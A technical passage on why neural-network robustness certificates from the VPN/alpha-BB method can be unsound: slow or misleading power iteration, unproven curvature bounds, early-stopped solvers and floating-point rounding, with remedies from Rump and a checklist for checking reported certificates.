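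Power iteration can converge slowly when other eigenvalues are close to the largest. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) studies networks designed so that their output never changes faster than their input, and constructs matrices with one eigenvalue of 1 and all the others equal to $1-\delta$. With 27 layers and 65,536 inputs, bringing the estimate for the whole network to within 10% can take at least 1,000 steps per layer, and bringing it to within 1% can take 10,000. Many programs stop much sooner. Optax, an optimisation library, has a default limit of 100 steps. For one of these matrices with 784 inputs, $\delta = 0.025$ and a starting vector with equal components, the estimate is still 2.1% too low after 100 steps.

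According to the article, training can also make the estimate less reliable, because a network trained to keep the estimate small may learn weights for which it is wrong. The same risk applies to training with a curvature penalty, so the final certificate should not reuse the estimates from training.

VPN's published pseudocode has no limit on the number of steps. It stops when two multiplications by the lower bounding Hessian change the unit vector by less than $10^{-6}$, and it returns half the last estimate without any safety margin. A small change shows only that the vector is close to some eigenvector, which need not be the dominant one. Take

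$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-1.9$ and $-0.1$. A start with two equal components is exactly the eigenvector for $-0.1$. The method stops at the first comparison and returns $\alpha = 0.05$ when 0.95 is necessary.

VPN starts from random entries between 0 and 1, which makes such a failure unlikely. How unlikely follows from the stopping rule. Let $t$ be the size of the starting vector's component along the dominant eigenvector, and $r$ the final estimate. Two multiplications followed by rescaling enlarge this component by a factor of $\rho^2/\|M^2v\|$, and the component cannot change by more than the whole vector does. Since $\|M^2v\|$ is at most $r^2$, this gives

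$$\rho \;\le\; r\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{10^{-6}}{t}} .$$

The estimate is at most 0.005% too low if $t$ is 0.01, and at most 0.5% too low if $t$ is 0.0001. With 784 pixels, the chance that $t$ is below 0.0001 is at most about one in 200. Raising α by 0.5% is therefore enough for nearly every start, and using the larger estimate from two independent starts reduces the chance of failure to about one in 40,000. These probabilities ignore rounding and don't prove that α is large enough.

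Underestimating the spectral radius often does no harm, because the lower bounding Hessian is loose. For the hidden unit of degree three used earlier to illustrate the interval Hessian, the spectral radius is 3.64 but the strongest downward curvature is only 1.21, so an estimate 66% too low would still be safe. If the unit's weight in the margin changes from 1 to $-1$, the strongest curvature is downward. The spectral radius is then 4.36 and the true downward curvature 4.32, so the estimate can be at most 0.9% too low. For networks of degree two, the interval Hessian has zero width, so any underestimate makes α too small when the dominant eigenvalue is negative.

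### Proving that α is large enough

A bound from above removes the problem. No eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, uses a sharper version due to Collatz. If $B$ has no negative entries and $x$ has only positive ones, then

$$\rho(B) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{(Bx)_i}{x_i} .$$

Replacing the entries of $M$ by their absolute values cannot lower the spectral radius, so the formula also bounds $\rho(M)$. Choosing $x = (1,\dots,1)$ gives the row-sum bound. Repeatedly replacing $x$ with $Bx$ usually tightens the bound quickly. For the degree-three unit with weight $-1$, the successive bounds are 5.40, 5.11, 4.39 and 4.38, compared with a true spectral radius of 4.36. Each is a valid upper bound, so the program can stop after any step.

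A program can apply the formula to the matrix of absolute values that VPN already uses for separate shifts, but this loses cancellation in the same way. For the two-input network certified earlier by hand, α would be 0.9 instead of 0.1.

Rump's main result keeps the signs of the matrix entries. It uses the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a symmetric matrix as $R^\top R$ with $R$ triangular. In exact arithmetic, the calculation fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Rounding errors could let it finish even when an eigenvalue is slightly negative, so Rump first subtracts a small constant from the diagonal, large enough to cover every rounding error the decomposition can make. If the decomposition of the reduced matrix then finishes, the original matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Rump calls the test "like a mathematical proof", provided that hardware and software work as specified.

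For α-BB, the matrix to test is $L_H + 2\alpha I$. For 784 inputs in double precision, the constant is about $9\times10^{-14}$ times the sum of the diagonal entries, so the test hardly increases α. A program can estimate α with the power method, add a small amount, and run the test. If the test fails, the program raises α and tries again. The added amount is necessary because the smallest valid α gives the matrix an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which no test subject to rounding can confirm.

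The test also works directly on an interval Hessian. The program subtracts a further constant from the diagonal of the midpoint matrix, then decomposes the result. This constant is an upper bound on the spectral radius of the matrix of radii, computed with the Collatz formula.

The decomposition takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. That is 160 million for an MNIST image, which is negligible. For an STL10 image it is about 7 trillion, and the matrix takes 6 gigabytes in double precision. This is demanding but feasible, since VPN needs only one α for each image and rival class.

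### A solver that stops early

Even with a valid α, gradient descent rarely reaches the exact minimum of the underestimator. The value it returns is the underestimator's value at the last point, which is at or above the minimum. On the interval $[0,2]$, the underestimator of the quartic is $L(x) = x^4 - 4x$, with a minimum of $-3$ at $x=1$. If gradient descent stops at $x=0.99$, it returns $-2.9994$, which is not a lower bound on $L$.

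The tangent at that point gives a valid bound. A convex function never falls below its tangents, and a straight line is easy to minimise over an interval. At 0.99 the slope is $-0.1188$, so the tangent is lowest at $x=2$, where it equals $-3.119$. With many variables, let $p$ be the solver's last point in the box and $q$ the gradient of $L$ there. Then, for every $x$ in the box,

$$L(x) \;\ge\; L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min\big\{\,q_i(l_i - p_i),\; q_i(u_i - p_i)\,\big\} .$$

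Each variable moves to its lower limit if the slope is positive and to its upper limit if the slope is negative. The correction needs only one gradient and is zero at the exact minimiser.

The correction can be large when the solver stops too soon, because many small slopes add up. If each of 784 pixels is in the middle of a range of width 0.1 and has a remaining slope of 0.001, the correction is 0.039. Running the solver longer usually shrinks it. On the quartic, stopping at 0.999 instead of 0.99 improves the tangent bound from $-3.119$ to $-3.012$.

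Without the correction, a program can certify a network that is not robust. For the two-input network with $\epsilon = 0.14$, the margin is $-0.006$ at the corner $(0.64, 0.36)$, so the network is not robust. If the descent stops just short of the corner, at $(0.63, 0.37)$, the underestimator is still 0.012 and an uncorrected program issues a certificate. The correction formula subtracts 0.018 and gives $-0.006$, so the corrected program doesn't issue a certificate.

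Running the solver for more steps is a simple way to spot the error, because an uncorrected "lower bound" then tends to fall, while a tangent bound tends to rise.

VPN's pseudocode uses the value from projected gradient descent as the lower bound, without correcting for incomplete convergence. The proof that gradient descent converges on convex functions does not justify this, because it describes what happens as the number of steps grows. The released program may still include such a correction, since pseudocode often leaves out numerical safeguards.

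The published results show no sign of false certificates where another solver could check them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared VPN with Gurobi in seven tests. In the four tests where VPN decided every image, both programs found the same number of robust images. In the other three, VPN certified fewer than Gurobi. Equal totals do not prove that the programs agreed on every image, and the comparison does not cover higher degrees, but frequent false certificates would probably have pushed VPN's totals above Gurobi's.

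### Rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can cause verifiers to give wrong results in practice. For a pretrained network, they searched efficiently for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in both its own calculations and the network's, accurately or conservatively.

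For the verifier's own calculations, the standard remedy is outward rounding. After every interval operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval still contains the exact result. Processors that follow the usual floating-point standard can round in a chosen direction. If a program can only round to the nearest number, Rump gives a substitute for sums and differences. Let $c$ be the computed result, $u = 2^{-53}$ the relative rounding error in double precision, and $\varphi = u(1+2u)$. The exact result then lies between the computed values of

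$$c - \varphi|c| \qquad\text{and}\qquad c + \varphi|c| .$$

*Verification methods*, a survey of rigorous computation, includes many ready-to-run algorithms for INTLAB, a MATLAB toolbox that provides such interval operations.

α-BB needs this care in only a few places. The program must round outwards when it bounds the Hessian and α, and when it evaluates the tangent bound at $p$. The descent that finds $p$ can run in ordinary arithmetic, even at low precision, because the tangent bound is valid at any point in the box. A poor $p$ makes the bound looser but not false.

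Outward rounding guarantees a bound on the network's exact output, but the deployed network also rounds. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ equals 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ equals 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the result of a calculation depends on the precision and the order of operations. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds the floating-point output in the environment where the network runs. That environment may change the order of operations from one run to the next. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval analysis, and claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of is practically sound.

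A positive margin of $10^{-7}$ is therefore weak evidence about a deployed classifier. One fix is to require a lower bound above the network's largest possible rounding error. Standard formulas bound the rounding error of a sum for any order of summation. For a weighted sum of 784 inputs in single precision, the error is at most about $4.7\times10^{-5}$ times the sum of the absolute values of the terms, or 0.005 if that sum is 100. The verifier has to carry these errors through the later layers, and the single-precision bound no longer applies if the hardware switches to a lower precision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem.

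### A checklist for reported certificates

If a verifier saves α, the final parts of the box, and the solver's last point for each part and rival class, a second program can recompute the bounds without repeating the search. Even without this record, a reader can ask the following questions.

1. Does the margin have continuous second derivatives throughout the box?
2. Does the curvature bound cover every point of the box, or only sampled points?
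3. Did the program prove that α is large enough, or estimate it with an iterative method?
4. Does each lower bound come from a tangent or a similar proof, or is it just the solver's last value?
5. Do the certified parts cover the whole box, with a positive lower bound for every rival class? A positive upper bound is not enough.
6. Did the program round outwards when it computed the curvature and the final bounds?
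7. Is the smallest lower bound larger than the rounding error of the network as deployed?
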